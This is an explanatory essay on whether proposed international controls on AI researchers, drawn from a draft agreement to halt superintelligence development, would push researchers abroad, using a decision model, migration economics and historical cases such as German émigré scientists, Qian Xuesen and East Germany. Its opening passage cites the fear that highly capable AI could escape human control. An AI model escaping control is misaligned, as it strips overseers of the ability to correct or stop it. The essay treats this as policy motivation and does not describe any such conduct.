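# Would controls on AI researchers drive talent to countries outside the regime?

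## What the proposed controls on AI researchers would require

Controls on AI researchers are rules that apply to the people who develop advanced AI systems, whereas most AI regulation applies to companies, computer chips or finished models. The rules can require researchers to register with an authority and give interviews about their work, and can limit what research they do, whom they do it for and where they travel. No international body enforces such rules today. They appear in proposals to halt work on the most capable AI systems (frontier systems) or to move that work into a single project under international supervision. Supporters fear that AI much more capable than people could escape human control or give its owners a dangerous amount of power.

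Critics object that the best researchers would move to a country outside the agreement or carry on in private projects, and that participating states could then no longer monitor the people they most wanted to watch. Talent flight here means the movement of researchers, or their work, out of reach of the controls because of the controls. It does not include moves made for other reasons, such as a better salary or a spouse's job.

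The strength of the objection depends partly on what the controls would require of researchers. Few would have reason to emigrate over an annual form, but more might if they were banned from doing the work they trained for.

### Why a limit on computing power leads to a limit on research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier to three inputs: compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run a model), algorithms, and data. Compute is the easiest for a government to see because the chips are expensive, few factories make them, and a frontier training run needs thousands. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans for a halt, including two of their own, and found that all five depend on substantial control over chips.

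A cap on compute weakens with time, however, because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms or data. If efficiency triples every year, reaching the same capability takes a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two.

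A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform that many, long enough to make cheating on such a cluster impractical. But if efficiency triples every year, the rate they take from past trends, the same chips could reach the same capability in about 80 days two years later, and in nine days two years after that. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers.

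Nobody knows very well how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. Epoch AI's best guess is ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and its author says the figure might change from one day to the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that argues for a halt, gives a much higher figure of 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That figure depends on subjective weights for different capability levels, and the median of the same data is 16. Even at two times a year, the bottom of the range, the compute needed for a given capability falls 32-fold in five years, which is a problem for a fixed cap.

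*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a rebalancing of model size against training data. If that is right, a cap on compute would already slow much of this progress, and a ban on new research would add less than its advocates suppose. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but shaky, because the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusion concerns runs a hundred thousand times larger. It also suspects that much of the measured improvement comes from better data. That would make any research ban harder to draft, because the people who clean and generate training data may not think of themselves as algorithm researchers.

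Average rates of progress also obscure sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry that another such step, or a wholly different approach to AI, could arrive with little warning. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Because a small experiment can run on a handful of chips that inspectors are unlikely to find, enforcing those restrictions means paying attention to the researchers themselves.

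### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI. It has no legal force, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and move every cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100 chips into supervised facilities. Two of the draft's articles concern researchers.

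Article VIII defines restricted research as work that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, or work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Examples include training methods that sharply raise capability or reduce the compute needed, techniques for spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

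An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue *controlled* research, but their government would monitor it and make it available to the division for review. *Prohibited* research (called "banned" in other versions of the text) would have to stop. The division could move the boundary as the field changed, so scientists could not be sure that a lawful project would stay lawful. Participating states also could not help prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or arranging collaborations.

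How many careers this would affect depends heavily on the wording. The version of *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader than the November text. It restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The second restriction might cover a large share of ordinary industrial machine learning.

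Article IX deals with checking. Each state would give a domestic agency the job of knowing the researchers and organisations that work near the restricted areas and telling them where the lines are. The agency would also run a secure channel through which scientists could report a restricted discovery made by accident. On top of this come international measures, which the draft offers as possibilities and not as a fixed list:

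- The United States and China would interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country in the room to prevent misconduct.
- The Research Controls division would monitor researchers' employment status.
- Auditors from the United States and China would work inside selected organisations, including former AI laboratories.

The interviews and employment monitoring would apply to people in adjacent fields and to people who used to work on restricted topics, so researchers who quit AI would still be covered. The proposal mentions inducements as well as penalties, citing the science centres that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

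Under the draft, each state would set its own penalties, in proportion to the violation and severe enough to deter. The same experiment could therefore lead to a fine in one participating state and a prison term in another. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. In a footnote, they suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

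The draft also contains no general travel ban. It includes visa bans as a way to put pressure on states or groups that try to build superintelligence in defiance of the agreement. The provisions that deal directly with individuals' movement mostly protect it. Participating states would offer asylum and safe-conduct documents to whistleblowers and their families, and the draft lists "restriction of movement" among the forbidden reprisals against them.

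### From registration to exit bans

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms by which governments could check that research has stopped. It presents them as candidates, some not yet ready and some perhaps undesirable on closer inspection. Many concern chips or models. Those that concern people range roughly from light to heavy.

Registration is the lightest of the proposed controls. Researchers whose expertise or current work makes a violation relatively likely would identify themselves to the authorities and accept monitoring. They might also attend briefings on the rules, the consequences of breaking them, and whistleblowing channels.

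Reporting requirements would demand more of researchers, and on a continuing basis. A researcher would register a research plan before starting controlled work and submit the results for review before publication. Organisations would keep meeting notes and code histories for inspectors, and from time to time several employees from different divisions would sign a statement that no restricted research was under way. The interviews and employment monitoring in Article IX also belong at this level. So does a proposal by Barnett and colleagues, who see no technological obstacle to it, that governments track the location and affiliation of key researchers to make sure that they have not joined a secret project. Researchers could still go anywhere under such a scheme, but the authorities would know where they went. Scher also lists polygraph tests, but notes that scientists have not established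 their reliability as a screening tool.

The controls would also limit the work itself. The main limit is the ban on prohibited research, which would end many frontier researchers' current jobs. Those who stayed in neighbouring fields might work under inspectors' supervision on devices that run monitoring software. If that were not enough, Scher suggests secured workplaces like those intelligence agencies use, where staff leave their personal devices outside. People with security clearances already accept such conditions, but a machine-learning researcher used to posting code in public would find them a very large change.

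A stricter control would be travel permission, under which a person needs official approval for each trip abroad. Neither Article IX nor the list of 28 mechanisms includes it. The closest thing to an endorsement comes from an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, in which Scher (2025) addressed whether AI researchers would lose their freedom of movement. He replied that the US government already tries hard to stop members of its military and intelligence services from defecting to enemies, and that the world could apply the same methods to AI if it were serious. He did not say which methods. China already requires travel permission, for its own reasons and outside any agreement to restrain AI. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, relays a Bloomberg report that key AI specialists at private companies such as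 Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before they go abroad, and that officials have extended the requirement to some spouses and children.

An exit ban, the heaviest control, bars a person from leaving the country. Chinese rules of September 2026 allow one for citizens who engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026). *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an agency report in The New Indian Express, describes the targets more loosely, as people whom the state deems a danger to industrial or technological security. Exit bans and travel permission requirements are both exit controls, which directly restrict the ability to leave. Lighter measures may give a researcher a motive to leave without preventing it.

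### How many people the controls would cover

Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to follow a significant fraction of the world's top AI researchers because there are so few of them. Their estimate of around 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies is rough. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers or announcements for six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail to count. In the talk a few months earlier, Scher had estimated the same group at 1,000 or 2,000.

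The number of people rises quickly as wider groups are included. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ nearly 900,000, though only a small fraction do core technical work. Millions or tens of millions of people probably have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

The smallest figure comes from David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon. In a 2025 interview, he estimated that he would trust "sub-150" people with an enormous compute budget to develop a frontier model. This is one manager's opinion about whom he would put in charge, and it leaves out the hundreds of others credited on every frontier model, but it suggests that a lot could depend on a few departures. Such people also move in groups. Luan joined Amazon in 2024 with several co-founders of his start-up Adept, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former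 OpenAI Exec Departs*.

How the controls would work depends on how many people they cover. Officials could know 150 people by name and offer each a generous reason to stay, but for 70,000 they would need forms, databases and standard rules. Most of those 70,000 would never have come close to building a dangerous system. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate, but this assumes that humans do most of the research. He expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect.

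### The forms that talent flight could take

People who propose these controls recognize that researchers might move abroad. Barnett writes that researchers who moved to states that are hard to monitor or refuse to cooperate would undermine both tracking and interviews. However, relocation is only one way to avoid the controls, and a control that blocks one way can leave others open.

In the plainest case, a researcher covered by the rules emigrates to a non-participating state and works there. Moving between two participating states would gain the researcher little, since both prohibit the same research, although the penalties might differ. The draft agreement counters emigration mostly by drawing in as many countries as possible and denying chips to the rest.

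Some researchers would leave before the rules applied to them, either while governments were still negotiating or as students and junior engineers whose work was not yet important enough for anyone to register them. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path to their agreement, from voluntary transparency through pilot inspections to binding limits. Any such path would give advance notice to people who might not want to work under those limits. Scher raises the same difficulty about hardware, where a government that expected inspectors in a year could use that time to build a hidden data centre.

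Researchers who are already abroad for a doctorate or a job when the controls begin may refuse to return. An exit control at home cannot bring them back, and may be the reason they stay away. Interviewers could reach them only with the host country's help.

Researchers can also work for a foreign project without moving abroad. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. They drafted the ban on assisting prohibited research partly so that each of the three states would be responsible for its share. This division of responsibility works only if all three states have joined the regime. If the company and the chips are in non-participating states, the employee's own government has to discover and stop the arrangement alone. Migration statistics will not help it do so, because the employee has not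 moved.

Finally, researchers may stay where they are and break the law in a private project. Private projects also include companies that work openly abroad, but one at home would have to be secret. Scher has in mind academics and small groups, some with ideological motives, who would make progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all. He expects criminal penalties to cut the total research effort steeply. Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people working on an alternative kind of machine intelligence with hardware that anyone can buy.

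## Why controls might drive researchers out, and why they might not

The best-known statement of the objection predates the MIRI draft. In 2023, when campaigners were calling for a pause on training large models, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause in Western countries would send the least safety-conscious researchers to laboratories based elsewhere, with some working remotely instead of moving. She also expected illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to use training hardware abroad, and other governments to court AI investment for a chance to leap ahead.

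### Five premises

Belrose offered these as predictions. Set out as an argument, the objection has five premises:

1. The controls make staying worth less to researchers.
2. Some of those researchers can leave.
3. A country outside the agreement will take them.
4. They can do frontier work there.
5. That work defeats the purpose of the agreement.

The conclusion holds only if all five conditions are met. If the controls barely affect researchers' working lives, they give them no new reason to leave. If researchers can't leave, the unhappy ones stay where inspectors can find them. Those who do leave will build nothing if no country will employ them or their new employer has no chips. And if their work only gains a month for a country that is far behind, the agreement survives.

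Someone could find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. If, as an illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 33% chance. But guessing the probability of each premise separately and multiplying would be a mistake, because some of them tend to be true together. For example, a government determined to have frontier AI would probably both recruit the researchers and buy them chips. And a one-in-three chance of failure would not reassure people who want the agreement because they fear human extinction.

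*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that the second premise could hold while the fourth fails. Redwood argues that the US president could easily stop a whole company from relocating by using export controls on its chips and emergency powers over its foreign transactions. Those measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but Redwood thinks the expertise in their heads is probably not enough to compete with the companies they left.

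### A simple model of the decision

Let *S* be the value that a researcher places on staying under the controls, *A* the value of working abroad, *C* the cost of moving, and *p* the chance that officials stop the attempt. Value here covers everything the person cares about, including pay, family, interesting work and conscience. A researcher whom officials stop has already paid *C*, returns to *S*, and suffers a penalty *L*. Leaving is worthwhile when

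(1 − *p*)(*A* − *S*) > *C* + *pL*

The left side is the gain from moving multiplied by the chance of success, and the right side is the expected cost of the attempt. Suppose *S* is 60, *A* is 90 and *C* is 20. With no obstacle at the border, the gain of 30 exceeds the cost, so the researcher goes. A 50% chance of failure cuts the expected gain to 15, so the researcher stays even if there is no penalty.

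A registration form would lower *S* only slightly, while a research ban might lower it a great deal. Political hostility can also lower it without any ban. *Building a Wall Around Science*, a statistical study of US–China tensions, reports a 10% higher rate of exit among ethnically Chinese researchers based in the United States.

Exit controls raise *p* and *L*, which keeps researchers in the country once the controls are in force but can prompt them to leave beforehand. Suppose a researcher values a career at home at 100 without controls and 40 with them, and a career abroad at 90, or 75 after moving costs. The controls have an even chance of taking effect next year.

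If the border will stay open, waiting is worth 87.5, because the researcher has an even chance of getting 100 or leaving later for 75. That is better than leaving today. If the controls would instead come with an exit ban that always works, waiting is worth only 70, an even chance of 100 or 40, and leaving today is better. The announcement then drives out someone who would otherwise have waited, and who would never have left if the controls had not arrived. With these numbers and an exit ban, the researcher leaves at once if the controls seem more than about 42% likely. With an open border, leaving early is never better than waiting, however likely the controls are.

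The effect depends on researchers having somewhere to go now and notice that controls are coming. A government that closed its border overnight would avoid most early departures, but a negotiated agreement cannot come as a surprise. Rumours of controls might also be enough to make researchers leave. One commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, expects that governments will probably nationalise the AI companies and make it illegal for researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else. One comment doesn't show how common that belief is, but anyone who holds it has a reason to leave before a government proposes anything.

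### Who would leave

Economists usually approach this question with a model that George Borjas adapted from earlier work by A. D. Roy. As Borjas (1988), in *Immigration and Self-Selection*, sets it out, each person compares earnings at home and abroad and moves if

(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀ − *π*) + (*ε*₁ − *ε*₀) > 0

Here *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are the average log earnings at home and abroad for people with the same education and other visible characteristics, and *π* is the moving cost as a share of home earnings. The *ε* terms measure how far above or below those averages this person would fall. The first bracket largely determines how many people leave. Who leaves depends on how widely the *ε* terms are spread in each country and how closely success in one country goes with success in the other.

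When that correlation is high and earnings are more spread out abroad, emigrants come from the top of the home distribution. Borjas describes such a home country as "taxing" its most able workers and "insuring" the least able. When the correlation is high but earnings are more spread out at home, emigrants come from the bottom. If the correlation is low or negative, the emigrants can be people who do badly under the home country's present system but would do well abroad, which Borjas calls refugee sorting. His example is a country where a new Communist government has confiscated the property of people who used to prosper.

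A ban on frontier research resembles both the tax and the takeover. It removes the best-paid work at home, while the same skill still earns as much abroad, where the pay can be very high. The blogger jhallard suggests in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. In the extreme case, frontier skill becomes nearly worthless at home, and the people who have the most of it flee. Belrose's prediction about attitudes follows from the same reasoning, because researchers who think the danger is imaginary see the least point in the ban and have the most to gain from joining a laboratory outside it.

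None of this implies that many people would leave, because selection can be strong even when few people move. Qualifications may also be a poor measure of the loss, since Borjas uses the model to show that emigrants can come from the most educated group but be its less productive members. *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants* traces differences in US earnings between equally qualified immigrants from different countries to conditions in their home countries. That evidence comes from ordinary immigrants, and a few hundred scientists with job offers may behave differently.

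Researchers who dislike the controls could also stay and argue against them. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, calls leaving "exit" and complaining from inside "voice", and argues that voice tends to stay weak where exit is easy. If so, a regime with an open border would lose some of its best-informed critics, who are the most able to identify badly drawn research rules. But the open border might also make officials more careful. In political scientist Scott Gehlbach's game-theoretic version of the idea, leaders can prevent damaging exits by choosing a suitable policy, and members who have a voice get a share of the resulting gain.

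The threat to leave is therefore useful even to people who never leave. AI companies have tried to use it against regulation, but Redwood argues that it should no longer work for them, since the government could block the move. Individual researchers can still use it unless an exit control stops them from leaving. Hirschman points out that differences in income and wealth make the ability to leave unequal, so the threat is much more useful to some people than to others. He later qualified the idea that exit weakens voice, writing in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that mass flight and mass protest together brought down the East German regime in 1989.

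### An illustration: 250 people or 30

Headcount is a poor measure of talent flight, as the following example shows. It uses a rough figure of 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies and assumes that 150 of them form a core who could lead the development of a frontier model. The departures in it are hypothetical.

If 5% of the staff left at random, 250 people would go, including on average seven or eight members of the core. If 30 members of the core left together, the staff would shrink by only 0.6%, but the core would lose a fifth of its members. A random loss of 250 people would almost never include that many core members.

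| | 5% leave at random | 30 of the core leave together |
|---|---|---|
| People leaving | 250 | 30 |
| Share of all staff | 5% | 0.6% |
| Core members leaving | 7 or 8 | 30 |
| Share of the core | 5% | 20% |

The difference is larger still if the work depends on teams. According to jhallard, the expertise behind a frontier model is divided among specialists in areas such as architecture, optimisation, reinforcement learning and numerical stability. The core might consist of 30 teams of five, each covering the specialisms that a project needs. If each person independently has a 5% chance of leaving, the chance that all five members of a given team leave is about one in three million, and the chance that at least one of the 30 teams leaves whole is about one in 100,000. A group that leaves by agreement can take six whole teams. Its members already know how their colleagues work and which experiments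 failed, so their new employer does not have to build up that knowledge among strangers.

The example probably exaggerates by treating the 150 as irreplaceable, since others might learn to do their work. Scattered emigrants can also teach, and 250 of them spread over ten countries might in time start ten respectable programmes. On the other hand, a group's departure is easier to anticipate. In the online discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the essay's author remarks that governments would find it politically easier to act on a clear mass exodus than on a trickle of people to Mistral, a French AI company. But thirty people may be few enough to look like a trickle.

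### A halt and a national project

People raise the same objection against proposals to put frontier AI under state control. Schneier and Sanders (2026) make one such proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, complaining that both companies promised to serve humanity and then gave in to market incentives. A nationalised company would still be trying to build frontier systems, so losing good researchers would weaken it whether or not anyone abroad gained. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that a nationalised laboratory in China could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computing power. Under a halt, a participating state has no frontier programme to weaken, so departures hurt it only through what the researchers do elsewhere.

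On the other hand, a national project gives frontier researchers a reason to stay, because it still offers them frontier work. The researchers most likely to leave would be those it did not hire and those who refused to work for the state. A halt gives neither group a comparable reason to stay, apart from permitted research and whatever governments will pay.

Some writers who take talent flight seriously still reject exit controls. Alexander Yen, a researcher in international relations at Oxford, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (2026) that Western countries became scientific hubs partly because talented people could leave as well as come. He would rather retain talented people with better funding and colleagues. He thinks the public could reasonably ask those whose training it funded for a cooling-off period between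 jobs, repayment, or reports on later employment. In the model above, most of these measures would raise *S* or *C* and leave *p* unchanged.

### Would most researchers simply stop?

Supporters of a halt reply that few researchers would emigrate or carry on in secret. Scher and colleagues write that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". In his paper on verification, Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its level before the agreement. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and says it is sensitive to how credible enforcement is.

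For 5,000 technical staff, 1–10% is equivalent to 50 to 500 people working full time, a range that includes the assumed core of 150. The remaining effort may produce almost nothing if it is spread among isolated people working secretly in their spare time, but the same number of hours in one well-equipped laboratory abroad could amount to a serious frontier project. The objection could therefore still hold even if the estimate is right.

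Scher's figure rests on several expected effects of a ban, some of which would hold up better than others if researchers moved abroad. One is deterrence through criminal law. People comply partly because they expect to be caught and punished if they don't, but leaving the country can reduce both risks. The draft agreement requires each state to stop prohibited research within its own jurisdiction, but has no provision for a citizen who moves abroad and does the same work legally.

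Loss of investment seems a stronger reason to think researchers would stay. A frontier training run costs far more than a group of researchers could raise among themselves, and ordinary investors do not knowingly finance crimes. But money can also move abroad, so enforcing the draft's ban on funding prohibited research there might require controls on private investment as well as on people.

Stigma might also discourage researchers from moving abroad to continue restricted work. Scher and colleagues cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning genetic material from highly dangerous microbes. But those biologists shared the worry behind the rules, and AI researchers are more divided. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues also cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading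 AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. Other countries may also treat the stigmatized work as a source of national pride.

Scher's forecasts about automation weaken the estimate further. As long as frontier research needs both experts and compute, losing 90% or more of the experts' effort is a severe setback. Once AI systems can do the research, he writes, compute alone is enough. A fall in human effort would then be a poor guide to the pace of progress. The objection would also weaken, because a country that wanted frontier AI would need chips and a capable model more than emigrant researchers.

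### One country, two countries or nearly all

The remaining reply is that if many countries joined, researchers would have few places to go. The strength of this reply depends on which countries have joined, and people on both sides often assume different sets of members.

The objection is most plausible if the United States acts alone. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* notes that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, where companies and governments would keep investing. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, but its *Mitigating pause failures* concedes that a national one might fail and calls for a treaty backed by sanctions. Researchers could join established foreign companies that already have chips and, in Mistral's case, many former employees of American laboratories. Yet their departure might change the outcome less than expected. Scher and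 colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, with or without emigrants.

A US–China agreement would stop both leaders. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest developer would then catch up with today's frontier, probably in a couple of years. They cite a comparison of countries by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so their estimate presumably assumes that each country keeps its present workforce. Talent flight could matter most in this case, because the countries next in line may lack the experience that unemployed American and Chinese researchers would bring. The policy writer Dean Ball addressed this case in questions reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026). He asked whether the two governments would have to revoke researchers' passports and restrict investment abroad, and how advocates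 of a pause should grapple with the fact that autocratic regimes commonly do both. He suggested that the agreement might need to include every country capable of hosting large data centres.

The MIRI draft is designed to achieve something close to that. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state. Members could buy AI chips, while holdouts might lose even remote access to chips and AI models in member countries. If sanctions failed, the draft would allow sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against a project to build superintelligence. A researcher considering a move to a holdout would have to weigh all this, which lowers *A* even without border controls.

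Belrose doubts that such an agreement can be achieved, because each country would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. She disagrees with Scher and colleagues mainly about the third premise. The reward for staying out grows as more countries join, since the last holdout would be the only country where everyone the ban had put out of work could lawfully be employed. The pressure on that country would also grow, and neither side has shown which would grow faster.

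Belrose's predictions about researchers explicitly assume that some countries stay out of the pause. She opposes a truly global pause for a different reason, which is that she fears the government needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Under such a pause, a researcher determined to continue would have almost nowhere to emigrate to and would have to work in secret at home. Stopping that would depend more on surveillance and informers than on border controls.

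## Historical cases of scientists who left, were held or were expelled

Governments have dismissed scientists, detained them and barred whole populations from leaving, and some of those scientists later built weapons or industries for another country. None of these governments was trying to halt a technology worldwide, but the cases give some idea of what experts can do after they move, and of whether people hurry to leave when they think a border is about to close.

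### Scholars dismissed in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933, about ten weeks after taking power, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", which meant anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. The law covered university staff. At first it exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The government ended these exemptions after the Nuremberg racial laws of September 1935.

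*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2023) identified 1,370 Jewish academics who lost their posts and traced nearly all of them. By January 1939, 74% had emigrated, compared with 31% of Germany's Jewish population. Emigration remained legal until 1941, although the state used a "Reich Flight Tax" to confiscate emigrants' assets. In terms of the researcher's decision model, the government made staying almost worthless and leaving expensive, but did little to stop people at the border.

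Whether an academic escaped depended partly on whom they had worked with. Because of the exemptions, some academics lost their jobs in 1933 and others two years later, for reasons that had little to do with their ability. Becker and colleagues used this difference in timing to compare people whose colleagues had gone early with people whose colleagues had not. Ten more ties to early émigrés made an academic about five percentage points more likely to emigrate by 1939. Academics with colleagues in Britain or the United States were more likely to move there and less likely to move elsewhere. For example, the mathematician Richard Courant, who left Göttingen in 1933, found his former colleague Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge, then a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York University.

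These ties mattered more in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, probably because a stranger could judge a chemist from a list of publications more easily than they could judge a historian. Frontier AI companies keep much of their best work unpublished, so a former colleague's recommendation might count for more in AI than it did in chemistry. If so, the first few people to settle in a non-participating state would make it easier for others to follow, and officials would gain most by persuading those first few not to leave.

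The departures did lasting damage in Germany. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities during the war. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The comparison may not hold for AI, because a laboratory can't train a frontier model without thousands of chips, however good its staff. Under a halt, the gains to the countries that receive researchers also matter more than the losses to the countries they leave.

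Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, tried to measure what the United States gained from émigré chemists. German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues compared 60 technology classes in which these émigrés held patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

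The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and the effect rose to 71%. The effect shrank when they allowed for trends that had begun before the émigrés arrived, so neither percentage is firm. The increase came from people who were new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American chemists already working in the fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, several years after the first dismissals.

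Counting emigrants would understate what a host country gains if they teach, but that gain can take years to appear. It would therefore threaten a halt meant to last a decade more than one meant to last 18 months. The gain came faster in physics. The émigrés Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe were at the core of the Manhattan Project, which built an atomic bomb by 1945. Little of that work appears in patents because it was secret. The émigrés had also joined a country with the money and industry to use what they knew.

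### Qian Xuesen

The United States later lost Qian Xuesen, an eminent rocket scientist, through its own security policy. He came from China as a student in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and advised the US military on rockets during and after the war. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The following year the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied, and the military withdrew his security clearance. He could no longer do much of his research, and he decided to return to China.

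American officials then stopped him from going. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. The government ordered his deportation but refused to let him leave for five years, partly because it hoped his knowledge of military technology would go out of date. He could teach at the California Institute of Technology, but needed permission to travel beyond Los Angeles County. In 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners, the government let him go. A year later he was running China's new missile research academy.

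China fired its first ballistic missile in 1960, tested a nuclear-armed one in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970. It is hard to say how much of this China owed to Qian, because the 1960 missile was a copy of a Soviet design, Soviet advisers worked in China until that summer, and other scientists had also returned from the West. Qian's special contribution was probably his experience more than any particular secret. He knew how to organise a missile programme, what to attempt first and how to train people for it, and he still knew this after five years of waiting.

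A frontier AI researcher's technical knowledge may become outdated faster than a rocket engineer's did in the 1950s, so delaying a researcher's departure by a year or two could help a halt. It would help less if the researcher's main skill were choosing research directions and running a team. Qian's case also suggests that an exit control has to be permanent, or at least outlast the work it is meant to prevent, and that a government may trade it away in an unrelated negotiation.

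Losing a clearance, as Qian did, is like losing permission to do restricted research, because both end a specialist's work but not their salary. But Qian was also accused of disloyalty, and his home country was eager to receive him. A ban on all researchers would not single anyone out in that way, though one that in practice fell on Chinese-born scientists might repeat the mistake made with Qian.

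### East Germany before the Wall

East Germany closed its border in stages over several years, which makes it the main historical test of early departure. According to *Republikflucht* (van Melis and Bispinck, 2006), about three million people left between 1945 and August 1961, from a population of less than 19 million. West Germany was an unusually easy destination because it treated them as citizens with full rights and they already spoke the language. East Germany fortified its western frontier in 1952, but people who reached East Berlin could still take a city train to West Berlin.

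The East German government tried many of the measures now proposed for controlling AI researchers. The police kept card indexes of people who might leave and recorded who withdrew large savings or bought an expensive camera, which an emigrant could sell in the West. Overworked officials failed to keep the cards up to date, and van Melis and Bispinck find that some of the monitoring drove out people it was meant to keep. Modern databases would make the records easier to maintain, especially for a few thousand researchers, but would not prevent the resentment that monitoring causes.

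Inducements to stay had mixed results. Specialists received cars, better flats and higher salaries, but many left anyway because West German employers offered more. One lung specialist used his generous travel permission to move everything in his house to the West before he fled. The East German government also kept adding reasons to leave. In 1957–58 it introduced rules for junior university staff that put political pressure on young scientists, who could escape it by taking a train.

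Two policy changes sharply reduced departures for a while, the first by making staying more attractive and the second by making leaving riskier. In June 1953, on Soviet instructions, the East German government eased its campaign against private businesses, Christians and political opponents. Monthly departures fell at once, then climbed again as officials returned to their old habits. In December 1957 parliament made unauthorised departure to West Germany a separate crime, and the police began to refuse most requests to visit the West. Departures fell to a low in 1959 before rising again.

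Departures rose again from early 1960. Many people had travelled west on a legal visit and not come back. With that route largely shut, more people crossed illegally in Berlin, and rumours spread that the government would close the border there too.

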